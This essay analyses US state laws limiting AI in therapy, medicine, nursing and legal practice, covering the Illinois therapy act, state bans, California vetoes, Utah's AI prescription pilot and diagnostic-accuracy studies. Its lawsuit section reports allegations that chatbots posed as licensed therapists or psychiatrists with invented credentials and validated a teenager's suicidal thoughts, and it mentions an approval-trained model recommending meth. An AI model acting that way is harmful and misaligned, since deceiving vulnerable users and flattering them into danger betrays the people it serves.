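Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2025, extends the ordinary licensing rule to software. Under section 20, no person or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health.

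The same section bars licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions or mental states, or communicate therapeutically with clients. Therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, so a therapist may not give clients a chatbot to confide in between appointments, even one the therapist monitors. AI may draft recommendations and treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves them, a human-decision rule within the broader ban.

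Section 15 lets therapists use AI to schedule appointments, process insurance claims, write up therapy notes, look for trends in anonymised data and find services to refer clients to. The therapist stays fully responsible for the results. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must first agree in writing to that particular use. Accepting an app's general terms does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later.

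The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate, hold a hearing and fine an offender up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm done. Critics say the law is too weak to be effective, according to *Illinois Outlaws AI in Therapy Sessions*. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a large technology company, but fines could add up if the department treated each conversation as a separate violation. The act does not specify how to count violations.

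The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional expressly excludes physicians, so its limits on therapists' use of AI do not apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the exclusion would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, which legislators can hardly have intended.

This law should protect jobs better than most rules that require a human decision, because the therapist has to do the slow part of the work. Suppose each appointment takes 50 minutes of conversation and 15 minutes of notes. Even software that wrote the notes unaided would save only 15 of the 65 minutes, or 23%. A doctor who approves an insurer's refusals has no similar minimum time to spend on each one.

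### Social workers led the campaign

The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW) was the main force behind the bill. *NASW-IL Initiative HB 1806 Passes IL Senate Unanimously* (NASW-Illinois, 2025) describes the bill as the chapter's own initiative and gives the Senate vote as 56 to 0. "We named the bill after WOPR", the chapter's lobbyist, Kyle Hillman, said in an NASW-Illinois press release. WOPR is the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. The state's licensing department, IDFPR (2025), described the act as joint work by the department, legislators and the chapter.

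NASW-Illinois appealed to both safety and professional interest. *Protect the Future of Mental Health*, a web page that asked members to write to their legislators, cited the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had been talking to a chatbot and warned that without a law "the integrity of our profession will be at risk". When the governor signed the bill, the chapter called it a win for the profession and for clients.

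Part of the act has nothing to do with AI. Unlicensed people, including therapists who had lost their licences, could previously offer therapy in Illinois as long as they avoided protected titles. NASW-Illinois explained to members in *NASW-IL Advocacy At Work* (2025) that the new law stops them. This is traditional occupational closure against human competitors, and concern about chatbots helped it pass.

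The American Psychological Association asked for title protection, a milder measure than a ban on AI therapy. In December 2024 its chief executive, Arthur Evans, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that pose as therapists. He argued that laws against unqualified people calling themselves psychologists should also apply to chatbots, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026). The association's head of health care innovation, Vaile Wright, preferred a uniform federal approach, according to Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025), published just after members of the House of Representatives had tried to stop states from regulating AI. Wright also told Congress that AI should "augment, not replace" a clinician's judgement, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Lawmakers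 advance new limits on mental health chatbots*.

The chapter thanked allies including the state medical society and the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois, but did not list the association among them. A state chapter won the stricter law, which is consistent with the link Carollo and colleagues found between state associations and licensing.

### Bans on therapy and bans on posing as a therapist

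Five states joined Illinois and Nevada in restricting AI therapy chatbots in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). The count includes laws of very different strength. *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, separates states that ban AI therapy from those that ban chatbots from posing as professionals or require them to disclose that they are AI.

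| State | What the law demands of companies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Do not program AI to provide professional mental health care, or claim that it can | In force July 2025 |
| Illinois | Do not offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | In force August 2025 |
| Vermont | Do not offer mental health services that AI delivers independently | In force June 2026 |
| Maine | Do not offer therapy unless a licensed professional delivers it | In force July 2026 |
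| Rhode Island | Do not offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | In force January 2027 |
| Colorado | Do not claim that AI provides psychotherapy or matches a professional's services | In force August 2026 |
| Tennessee | Do not present AI as a qualified mental health professional | In force July 2026 |
| Idaho | Do not present AI as a mental health professional | Enacted spring 2026 |
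| Nebraska | Disclose that the service is AI, and do not present it as designed for professional care | Enacted April 2026 |
| Utah | Disclose that the chatbot is AI | Enacted 2025 |

Nevada's law, Assembly Bill 406, took effect a month before the Illinois act and is stricter in one respect, because it has no exception for treatment plans that a therapist has approved. Therapists in Nevada may use AI only for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and managing records, and must check the accuracy of whatever it compiles, according to Helms (2025), in *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements*, a memo to a California licensing board. But the Illinois act has had more influence on how other bills are drafted. Helms notes that a Pennsylvania bill has essentially the same definitions as the Illinois act.

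Colorado is the hardest case to classify. The law's sponsor, Representative Gretchen Rydin, said that it prohibits AI from providing therapy independently, as Digital Health Insights (2026) reported, and Becker's lists it as a ban on therapy chatbots. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), describes a narrower law. Licensed therapists may let AI talk to a client only if they take part in real time. For everyone else, it is a deceptive trade practice to imply that their AI is a therapist, provides psychotherapy or keeps conversations confidential as a therapist would, so the rule does not cover a chatbot that makes no such claims.

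Colorado also exempts self-help, coaching, guided meditation and journaling tools, and FDA-regulated products, if they do not diagnose or treat disorders and they disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. The final House vote was 64 to 0. Governor Polis signed the bill on 3 June 2026, a few weeks after vetoing the bill requiring drivers in driverless trucks.

Therapists lost in California, although they had even more organised support there. The California Psychological Association, the marriage and family therapists' association, an association of behavioural health providers and a health workers' union sponsored Senate Bill 903, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*. The bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Technology companies, the Chamber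 of Commerce, the state's hospitals and the California Medical Association opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he thought it too broad, particularly because it would have required a professional to directly approve routine screening results. The same day, he signed Assembly Bill 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed clinicians. California's therapists therefore share a general protection with other clinicians but have no ban specific to therapy.

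Unlike the Illinois act, the vetoed bill would have made employers responsible for lawfully deploying any AI tool that they required or authorised therapists to use. Therapists who work for hospitals and clinics have little say over the software there, which may help explain why a union sponsored the bill and hospitals fought it.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious evidence of harm comes from lawsuits by parents. Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old in the NASW campaign, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense use of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother alleges that one chatbot falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of a Texas boy with autism, known in court papers as J.F., allege that Character.AI's chatbots led him to become violent towards them and lose 20 pounds. One character, a fictional psychologist,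 told J.F. that his childhood had been "robbed".

A third suit concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, alleges that over several months the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to relatives and gave advice on methods. According to the committee analysis, the suit was pending in July 2026.

These are allegations, and even if a court accepted all of them, three cases among many millions of users could not show how often chatbots cause harm. But they do show what kind of user and product to worry about, since all three users were teenagers and none was using a product built to deliver therapy.

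Other examples in the campaign are weaker. The Illinois licensing department cited a chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. That response appears to come from an experiment in which Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues deliberately trained a model to win the approval of simulated users. It is a good warning about such training, but it is not evidence about a therapy product on sale.

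### Trials of therapy chatbots

Researchers have tested purpose-built therapy chatbots in randomised trials, which, unlike lawsuits, can measure average effects. The first well-known trial tested Woebot, which chose from replies that its developers had written in advance. It taught cognitive behavioural therapy, a method that helps people notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Among the seventy college students who took part, those who used Woebot had less severe depression after two weeks than those who received an e-book about depression.

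Unlike Woebot, newer chatbots can use generative AI to write their own replies. In March 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of one such chatbot, Therabot. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot for four weeks (106 people) or join a waiting list (104). Among participants with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The 3.5-point difference is about 0.85 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large. Anxiety and eating concerns also improved more with Therabot.

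The trial is good evidence that Therabot was better than no treatment over a few weeks, but a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because people on it know they are getting nothing. The trial did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist, and the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, which a commercial app may not do. In the committee analysis, the typical benefit of therapy chatbots was about half that of cognitive behavioural therapy from a person, mostly for people with low to moderate symptoms.

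For many people, the alternative to AI therapy is no therapist. Nearly half of American adults with mental health needs report obstacles to care, such as cost, stigma or scarcity, according to the same analysis. Hillman, the Illinois lobbyist, called the idea that AI can fill the shortage "a dangerous myth". The trials do not settle that argument, but a benefit half as large, at a tiny fraction of the cost, could still do a lot of good for people who would otherwise get no care.

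### Do the laws fit the evidence?

The Illinois act appears only loosely tied to preventing harm. It clearly covers a company that offers an "AI therapist", even one as carefully tested as Therabot, and it has no exemption for products that prove safe and no expiry date. Colorado's law and the vetoed California bill both made room for products that the FDA oversees, but that route is hard to use. Woebot's makers closed their consumer app, which had served about 1.5 million people, in 2025, partly because of difficulties with FDA authorisation and partly because of competition from general chatbots.

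It is much less clear whether the Illinois law covers those general chatbots. NASW-Illinois tells its members that it covers any chatbot that offers diagnosis, advice or emotional support, and any "coach" that gives therapeutic advice. A company could reply that its assistant does not purport to offer therapy, and that the act defines therapeutic communication as something that happens "in a clinical or professional setting". These arguments would be stronger for ChatGPT than for a character that calls itself a psychologist. In Colorado, a company could probably rename its therapist a coach, remove any claim to treat disorders, add the required notice and keep offering much the same product.

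Bans on AI therapy risk pushing people from products built for therapy to products that were not. In one survey that the committee cites, nearly half of respondents with mental health challenges had used a chatbot for psychological support, and most had found it helpful. The bans do little to reach this group, and therapists still have to compete with chatbots that are not marketed as therapy.

California's Senate Bill 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, fits the lawsuits better, though it reserves no work for therapists. It requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, the kind of chatbot Setzer and J.F. used, and lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parents, sue the company, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

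### The free-speech challenge

Therapy consists largely of words, and the First Amendment to the American constitution limits the government's power to regulate speech. The Supreme Court considered how far the amendment protects talk therapy in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about human therapists. Kaley Chiles, a licensed Christian counsellor, challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, which is therapy meant to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. The state defended the ban as a regulation of health care.

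On 31 March 2026 the Court ruled 8 to 1 for Chiles, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban* (2026) reported. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law "censors speech based on viewpoint". Such a law faces strict scrutiny, meaning the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts to apply that test.

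Therapists' associations were on the losing side. NASW, the American Psychological Association and other health organisations had argued that talk therapy is medical treatment requiring years of training, not just conversation, according to NASW's *What Social Workers Need to Know About the Supreme Court's Decision*. The same argument supports reserving therapy for licensed people. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, warned that the ruling could undermine states' authority to regulate medical care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026).

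*Chiles* does not settle whether the AI bans are constitutional. Illinois's law does not tell therapists which views to express, and it applies to a chatbot whatever advice it gives. The state can defend it as an ordinary licensing law that determines who may practise. A company could answer that the law still restricts speech according to its purpose, since the same chatbot may chat about football but may not comfort someone as treatment. American courts often apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech by its subject, even when those laws are neutral between viewpoints.

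If a court applied that test to AI therapy, the trials would matter a great deal. Illinois would have to explain why protecting the public required a total ban rather than testing, human monitoring or safeguards for children. Tennessee could defend its law more easily, because states may punish misleading commercial claims, such as a chatbot's claim to be a qualified therapist. Illinois's ban, the strongest protection for therapists, may therefore also be the most vulnerable in court.

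### Lower status, stricter law

Status doesn't seem to determine which occupations win protection from AI. American therapists have less prestige than physicians and earn less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2024 at about $61,000 a year for social workers and $94,000 for psychologists, against at least $239,000 for physicians. If status were decisive, physicians would have the strictest AI laws, and psychologists would have better protection than social workers. But in Illinois, social workers led the push for a single law that covers both social workers and psychologists.

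Organisation fits the Illinois result better, especially if it includes how weak the opponents were. The Illinois bill did not cover physicians, and the medical society supported it. In California, hospitals, doctors and technology companies all opposed the therapists, and the California bill failed despite having four sponsors and almost no votes against it. Higher status may have helped the Californian doctors, but they also had powerful allies, and Newsom's stated objection was about screening.

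The risk of harm probably explains why so many states acted within about a year, but it does not explain why their laws differed so much, since legislators in Idaho and Maine could read about the same deaths. The five states that banned the service all had Democratic legislatures, while Republican-controlled Tennessee, Idaho, Nebraska and Utah chose rules about false claims or disclosure. Ten states are too few to prove much, but the split matches Carollo and colleagues' finding that Democratic control has made new occupational rules more likely since 1980.

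Moral objections may also have played a part. Hillman's argument that therapy requires human connection would apply even to a chatbot that got better results than human therapists, and surveys suggest that much of the public wants therapists to be human. Therapists also needed a new law more than physicians did. Older laws already protected much of physicians' work, since a chatbot cannot lawfully prescribe drugs or perform surgery. But a chatbot can at least attempt almost everything a therapist does in a session.

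## Physicians and nurses: human decisions and protected titles

Physicians and nurses look after the same patients, so comparing them holds harm roughly constant. A tenfold overdose of a blood thinner does the same damage whether a doctor wrote the wrong number or a nurse misread the right one. A missed diagnosis is usually the doctor's mistake, but the potential harm is similar enough that, under the harm explanation, both should get similar protection from AI.

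Physicians and nurses differ much more in status and union strength. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for registered nurses at about $94,000 in May 2024, less than half the figure for physicians, who also train for many more years. Nurses have the bigger unions. The California Nurses Association has more than 100,000 members, and its national union, National Nurses United, has more than 225,000. Physicians should therefore be ahead if status decides who wins protection, and nurses should be ahead if union strength does.

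### Insurers need a person to refuse care

The first AI laws protecting physicians were aimed at insurers. American insurers often must approve a treatment before paying for it, and they can refuse if they judge it medically unnecessary. A California law of September 2024 bars insurers from leaving that judgement to software and requires a licensed physician or another licensed health professional to make it, BenefitsPRO (2024) reported.

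Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). Nebraska's law only stops insurers from using an algorithm as the sole basis for a refusal. Arizona's bill was originally about AI, but it became a general rule that the insurer's medical director must personally review each refusal, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's law is the strictest of the four. It bars automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly", but allows insurers to use AI for administrative support and to detect fraud.

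The difference matters for jobs, because a "sole basis" rule lets software write a refusal that a doctor can approve quickly. The Texas wording might stop the software from drafting the reasons, which would keep the doctor's review slow, but that depends on what regulators count as "partly" making a decision.

Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Minnesota, Utah and Washington passed similar laws in 2026. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) finds that the laws it reviewed all let an insurer use AI but not rely on it alone to deny care. Georgia's law expressly allows AI to take part in decisions and requires a licensed provider's approval only for refusals. Software can therefore approve care without human review, and an insurer that automated all its approvals would need fewer medical reviewers while still obeying the law.

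The doctors who gain most are probably those whose treatments insurers refuse, rather than the reviewers, who work for insurers. In a survey that the American Medical Association (AMA) published in early 2025, 61% of physicians were concerned that insurers' AI was increasing refusals. Two other laws protect doctors' income even more directly by restricting downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service. Indiana now forbids insurers to downcode based on AI alone, without a professional's review of the patient's record, and Illinois will require a physician-led review from 2028, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Downcoding happens after the patient has had the treatment, so the public-interest case for these rules is weaker. Indiana's law also binds doctors, who may not submit claims written by AI until someone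 has checked them.

The federal government has moved towards AI review. Since January 2026 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, has paid technology companies to screen requests for selected treatments in six states, though licensed clinicians still make any final refusal. The House Appropriations Committee voted in June to cut off funding for the screening, but the spending bill had not passed by late July.

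### Doctors may use AI as they choose

The rules on doctors' own use of AI are much looser. Texas Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or a course of treatment if they tell their patients, stay within the scope of their licence and review every record the AI creates.

California's Medical Practice Act already allows only a licensed "natural person" to diagnose and treat patients, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The act lets physicians use AI tools, and it does not require them to see a patient in person or in real time if remote care meets the usual professional standard. A doctor can lawfully read an AI's summary of a patient's written answers, agree with its proposed diagnosis and move on to the next patient.

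Assembly Bill 1979, signed in September 2026, adds to this from January 2027. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still use independent judgement when software informs their care. They may not use AI to perform on its own any clinical function the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in such functions.

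These rules protect the doctor's discretion, in an arrangement that Abbott would have called subordination. A clinic could still use AI to shorten consultations and employ fewer doctors, so the rules do not protect the number of jobs.

This is close to what the AMA has lobbied for. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which emphasises assistance, and in its surveys the share of doctors using some form of AI at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. At a meeting of insurance legislators in the summer of 2025, the AMA supported limits on how health plans use AI to decide claims, while insurers called any model law premature. The AMA has favoured restricting insurers' use of AI while leaving doctors room to use it themselves, which is consistent if the goal is to keep doctors in charge.

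### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctors have had less success in keeping one of their most routine tasks, renewing prescriptions. When someone with high blood pressure runs out of a drug that is working, a prescriber usually has to authorise more. The diagnosis and treatment are already settled, so the decision involves little of the reasoning that, on Abbott's theory, protects work from outsiders.

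Neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. But Utah officials waived the requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A 2024 law let the state do this by setting up a regulatory "sandbox", in which Utah's Office of AI Policy can relax rules for a company while watching how its product performs.

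In January 2026, Doctronic became the first health company to prescribe this way. Its pilot covers around 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Under the agreement, a licensed physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they go to a pharmacy. After that, the software can send renewals without prior approval.

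The state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension on 20 April. It complained that nobody had consulted it before the launch and argued that overseeing refills is reserved for licensed practitioners for safety reasons. State officials refused the next day. They pointed out that a physician was still checking every renewal and promised to consult the board on future agreements, as Manatt Health reported. Public Citizen, a consumer group, repeated the board's demand in May.

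By October, in a further setback for the board, Utah's pilots had expanded to three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two of the state's largest hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, attributes the policy to the shortage of clinicians.

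The evidence on safety is limited. Doctronic's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations in 2025 found that its AI and the human clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases and on the leading diagnosis in 81%. But urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug, and agreement with clinicians does not show that either was right. The pilot's first phase can show how often physicians reject a renewal, but little about patients who should have changed drugs and did not, because that harm may take months to appear. With 250 renewals per drug class, a rare dangerous interaction might also never come up.

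South Carolina's optometrists had more success opposing the online eye test, even though a licensed doctor approved every prescription there too. They had a trade association that could lobby legislators. Utah's Medical Licensing Board and the office that runs the pilot are both part of the state's Department of Commerce, so the board was objecting to a decision its own department had already made. The large employers of doctors also sided against the board.

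Elsewhere, attempts to let AI prescribe have mostly stalled. The Healthy Technology Act, a federal bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved the system. The bill went to committee, and Manatt Health's list of congressional activity on health AI up to July 2026 does not include it. Idaho and Iowa considered bills based on a model from the Cicero Institute, a think tank. The bills would have created a new licence for AI providers and a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice to issue it, but both legislatures adjourned without passing them. Since April 2026, Delaware has barred any non-human entity from holding a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant.

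Payment rules may do more than licensing bills to bring AI into medical care. In June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for an AI product that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits their clinician sets. In July Medicare began a programme for chronic conditions that pays between $180 and $360 per patient a year, well below the going rate for comparable services. Manatt Health expects participants to depend heavily on automation. A doctor will still set the limits, but at those rates cannot spend long on each patient.

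### Nobody but a nurse may be called one

The laws written specifically for nurses mostly protect their titles. Oregon's House Bill 2748, passed in 2025, prohibits non-human entities, including AI agents, from using eight titles and their abbreviations. They include registered nurse and nurse practitioner, as well as certified nursing assistant and certified medication aide, two jobs with short training and low pay. Delaware's 2026 law reserves titles for both nurses and physicians.

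California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, covers all the licensed health professions. It bars companies from using terms or phrases, in advertising or AI output, that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the licensing boards can seek court orders, according to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). This rule for counting violations is clearer than the one in the Illinois therapy act, and it could make mislabeling a chatbot with a million users very expensive.

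Title rules address a real problem, because patients who believe a nurse is advising them may trust the advice more than they should. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the maker of Character.AI after one of its chatbots allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number. The state relied on its existing law against practising medicine without a licence, so it did not have to show that anyone had been hurt.

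But a title rule costs the seller of the software almost nothing. Hippocratic AI, a Californian company, became known in 2024 for voice agents that phone patients at around $9 an hour, a fraction of a nurse's wage. In Oregon such a company has to call its product something like a "care agent", but it can still make the same calls at the same price. The support for California's bill suggests that the industry saw title rules this way. Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), who wrote the bill, said that health professionals, privacy advocates and "even AI developers" backed it.

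### The nurses' bill

The California Nurses Association originally wanted to keep AI out of a large part of nurses' daily work, as well as protect their title. It sponsored Assembly Bill 1979, the law that now protects clinicians' judgement, and a companion, Assembly Bill 2575. The wording of Assembly Bill 1979 changed considerably before it reached the governor.

| Stage | What the bill required |
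|---|---|
| Union's fact sheet, March 2026 | AI may not carry out patient assessments, diagnoses, hand-offs between staff, clinical documentation or other work that requires a licensed person's judgement |
| Text before the Assembly's privacy committee, April | AI may not replace professional judgement in assessment, patient education, hand-offs and similar duties |
| Committee's proposed amendments, April | No clinical decision may rest solely on software, and a professional must use independent judgement in approving it |
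| Law as signed, September | Employers must take reasonable steps so that professionals keep the ability to use their own judgement, and AI may not independently do work reserved for licensees |

The early versions would have restricted AI triage, since deciding how urgently a patient needs care is part of assessment. The union was concerned about jobs as well as safety. Its president, Sandy Reding, said in a statement from National Nurses United that employers wanted to use AI "to replace as many of us as possible to cut labor costs". In its fact sheet, the union accused them of putting those savings ahead of safe staffing, yet neither bill required a specific number of nurses.

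Doctors were among the bill's opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) quotes the California Medical Association's objection that the bill would prohibit AI in core clinical work even under a physician's direct supervision. The association had a point, because many hospitals already use software that warns of a patient's decline or summarises a long record, and a literal reading of the March version could have covered both. A coalition of hospitals, insurers and physicians called the bill an effective ban on AI in health care.

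After the amendments, the hospitals went from opposing the bill to a neutral position, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026). The governor's office then announced the nurses' law in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call".

The companion bill went further in protecting workers who disagree with an AI tool. Employers would have had to notify staff about the AI tools they were using, and could not have punished a worker solely for overriding a tool or relying on it. A company sued over a harmful recommendation could not have avoided liability by blaming the worker who failed to override it. Without such a provision, a law requiring human decisions can leave a nurse responsible for software she did not choose and has little time to check.

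Opponents thought the bill would endanger patients. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter for hospitals, physicians and insurers, argued that workers could ignore life-saving alerts and that a hospital could be liable for disciplining someone whose override had hurt a patient. The bill struggled in the 40-seat Senate, where it first drew 18 votes in favour and 10 against, with 12 senators not voting, before the chamber agreed to reconsider it, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026).

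Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. Nonalgorithmic points out that his message did not mention the part about blame. The vetoed therapy bill would also have limited AI triage by stopping software from judging how urgent a mental health patient's symptoms were. California's nurses therefore got neither a restriction on AI triage nor protection for overriding it.

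### How accurate AI is at diagnosis and triage

Lawmakers following the evidence on harm would give the firmest protection to the work AI does worst, but diagnosis appears to be work it does well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who used their ordinary references scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the second group, so it also outperformed the doctors who could consult it.

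In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues also used real records from a Boston emergency department, because written test cases are tidier than real ones. With only the information available when the patient arrived, OpenAI's o1 model gave the right or nearly the right diagnosis about two-thirds of the time, against about half for each of two experienced physicians. The test covered fewer than a hundred patients, and the physicians, like the model, read records instead of examining anyone. Still, these models date from 2023 and 2024, and today's are much stronger.

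Triage is closer to nurses' work, and human accuracy at it is not very high. Sax and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million emergency visits in northern California and estimated that the urgency score, which nurses usually assign, was wrong in about a third of them. Most of the errors overstated the urgency. Williams and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 notes on pairs of emergency patients and asked which patient needed care more urgently. It was right 89% of the time, and on a smaller sample it did about as well as a physician. Neither study tested the part of triage that depends on seeing the patient, such as noticing that someone is grey and sweating.

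AI does worse when patients have to describe their own problem. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave about 1,300 members of the public invented medical scenarios. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who could use any source they liked. This supports having a skilled person, such as a nurse, question the patient.

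The evidence for human checking is mixed. The Assembly committee's analysis describes an AI that a hospital trained on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients, and that recommended sending people with asthma home. Asthma patients in the data had died less often only because hospitals gave them extra care. The model was accurate about the past, but following its recommendation would have killed people, and it took someone who understood the illness to see why. However, clinicians may also adopt the mistakes they are supposed to catch. In a 2023 experiment cited in the same analysis, clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly by themselves, but only 62% after advice from a deliberately biased model.

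The evidence gives some support for having a trained person gather the information, and less for requiring that person to approve each answer. It does not justify protecting the doctor's diagnosis more firmly than the nurse's assessment.

### Status, the scope of the licence, or bargaining power

Much of the gap comes from the licence itself. The strongest clause in California's new law bars AI from independently performing any function that the law reserves for a licensed person. This clause protects physicians more than nurses because more of physicians' work is reserved. Diagnosis, surgery and most prescribing are reserved for physicians. Nurses are licensed too, but more of their day consists of work that a hospital may lawfully give to others, such as measuring blood pressure, reminding patients to take tablets and filling in records. The new law also expressly permits AI for documentation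 and messages that involve no professional judgement.

The clause against AI directing unlicensed staff helps nurses in particular, because a hospital might otherwise replace a nurse with a cheaper assistant who follows the AI's instructions. The union had sought this rule from the start.

Status is a weaker explanation. Doctors arguably have a broad licence because of their prestige, and Newsom gave them the most prominence when publicizing a law that nurses had sponsored. But prestige did not help Utah's medical board. The doctors' association did succeed in narrowing the nurses' bill, though the hospitals, the insurers and the Chamber of Commerce were on its side, so it is unclear how much its own standing mattered.

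Union strength explains why the nurses had a bill and helps explain where it failed. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in 2026 Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that California's unions had made a condition of supporting any presidential campaign by him. The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. Unions could win limits on surveillance and automated dismissal, but in health care they also faced opposition from the medical profession, some of whose members own or run the practices that would have had to comply.

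Nurses have done better where they bargain over staffing numbers. In January 2026 nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at New York City hospitals, and their union said the contracts it won included safeguards on AI for the first time. California's nurses already had a staffing mandate, which they had campaigned for in the 1990s. It requires hospitals to have at least one licensed nurse for every five patients on general wards and one for every two in intensive care. A general ward with 30 patients therefore needs at least six nurses on each shift, however much of the paperwork AI takes over. No law limits how many patients a doctor with good software may see, so California's nurses have stronger protection for their jobs than doctors do, although doctors have stronger protection for their decisions.

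## Lawyers: a monopoly that already existed

Therapists in Illinois had to win a new statute before the state could stop unlicensed people, let alone chatbots, from treating clients. When chatbots began to give legal advice, lawyers already had a rule that seemed to forbid it. In most American states, someone without a law licence who tells a neighbour how to answer a lawsuit breaks the law, even if the advice is free and correct.

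### What counts as practising law

Many early American states let almost anyone act as a lawyer. New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court refused a brief signed by a plaintiff's unlicensed agent, reasoning that the licence protected litigants against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

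Companies became the bigger rival later in the century, as legal work spread from courtrooms into contracts and paperwork that a firm could sell without employing a lawyer. Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917. Another wave of stricter rules came during the Great Depression, when lawyers were short of work. That timing fits the private-interest theory, although unqualified advisers did also hurt people.

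The rules now reach far beyond the courtroom. In Illinois, practising law includes preparing court papers and legal documents, managing proceedings and, in general, all advice to clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026). People may still represent themselves, and anyone may publish general information, such as a book on how to contest an eviction, but applying the law to another person's particular case requires a licence.

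Attorneys general, prosecutors and state bars all enforce the rules, and private companies occasionally sue. Offenders can face prison in some states, but prosecutors rarely bring charges. In Washington State the offence could be a felony, yet the board responsible for enforcement found that prosecutors had little interest in such cases. Enforcement therefore depends largely on who complains and about whom.

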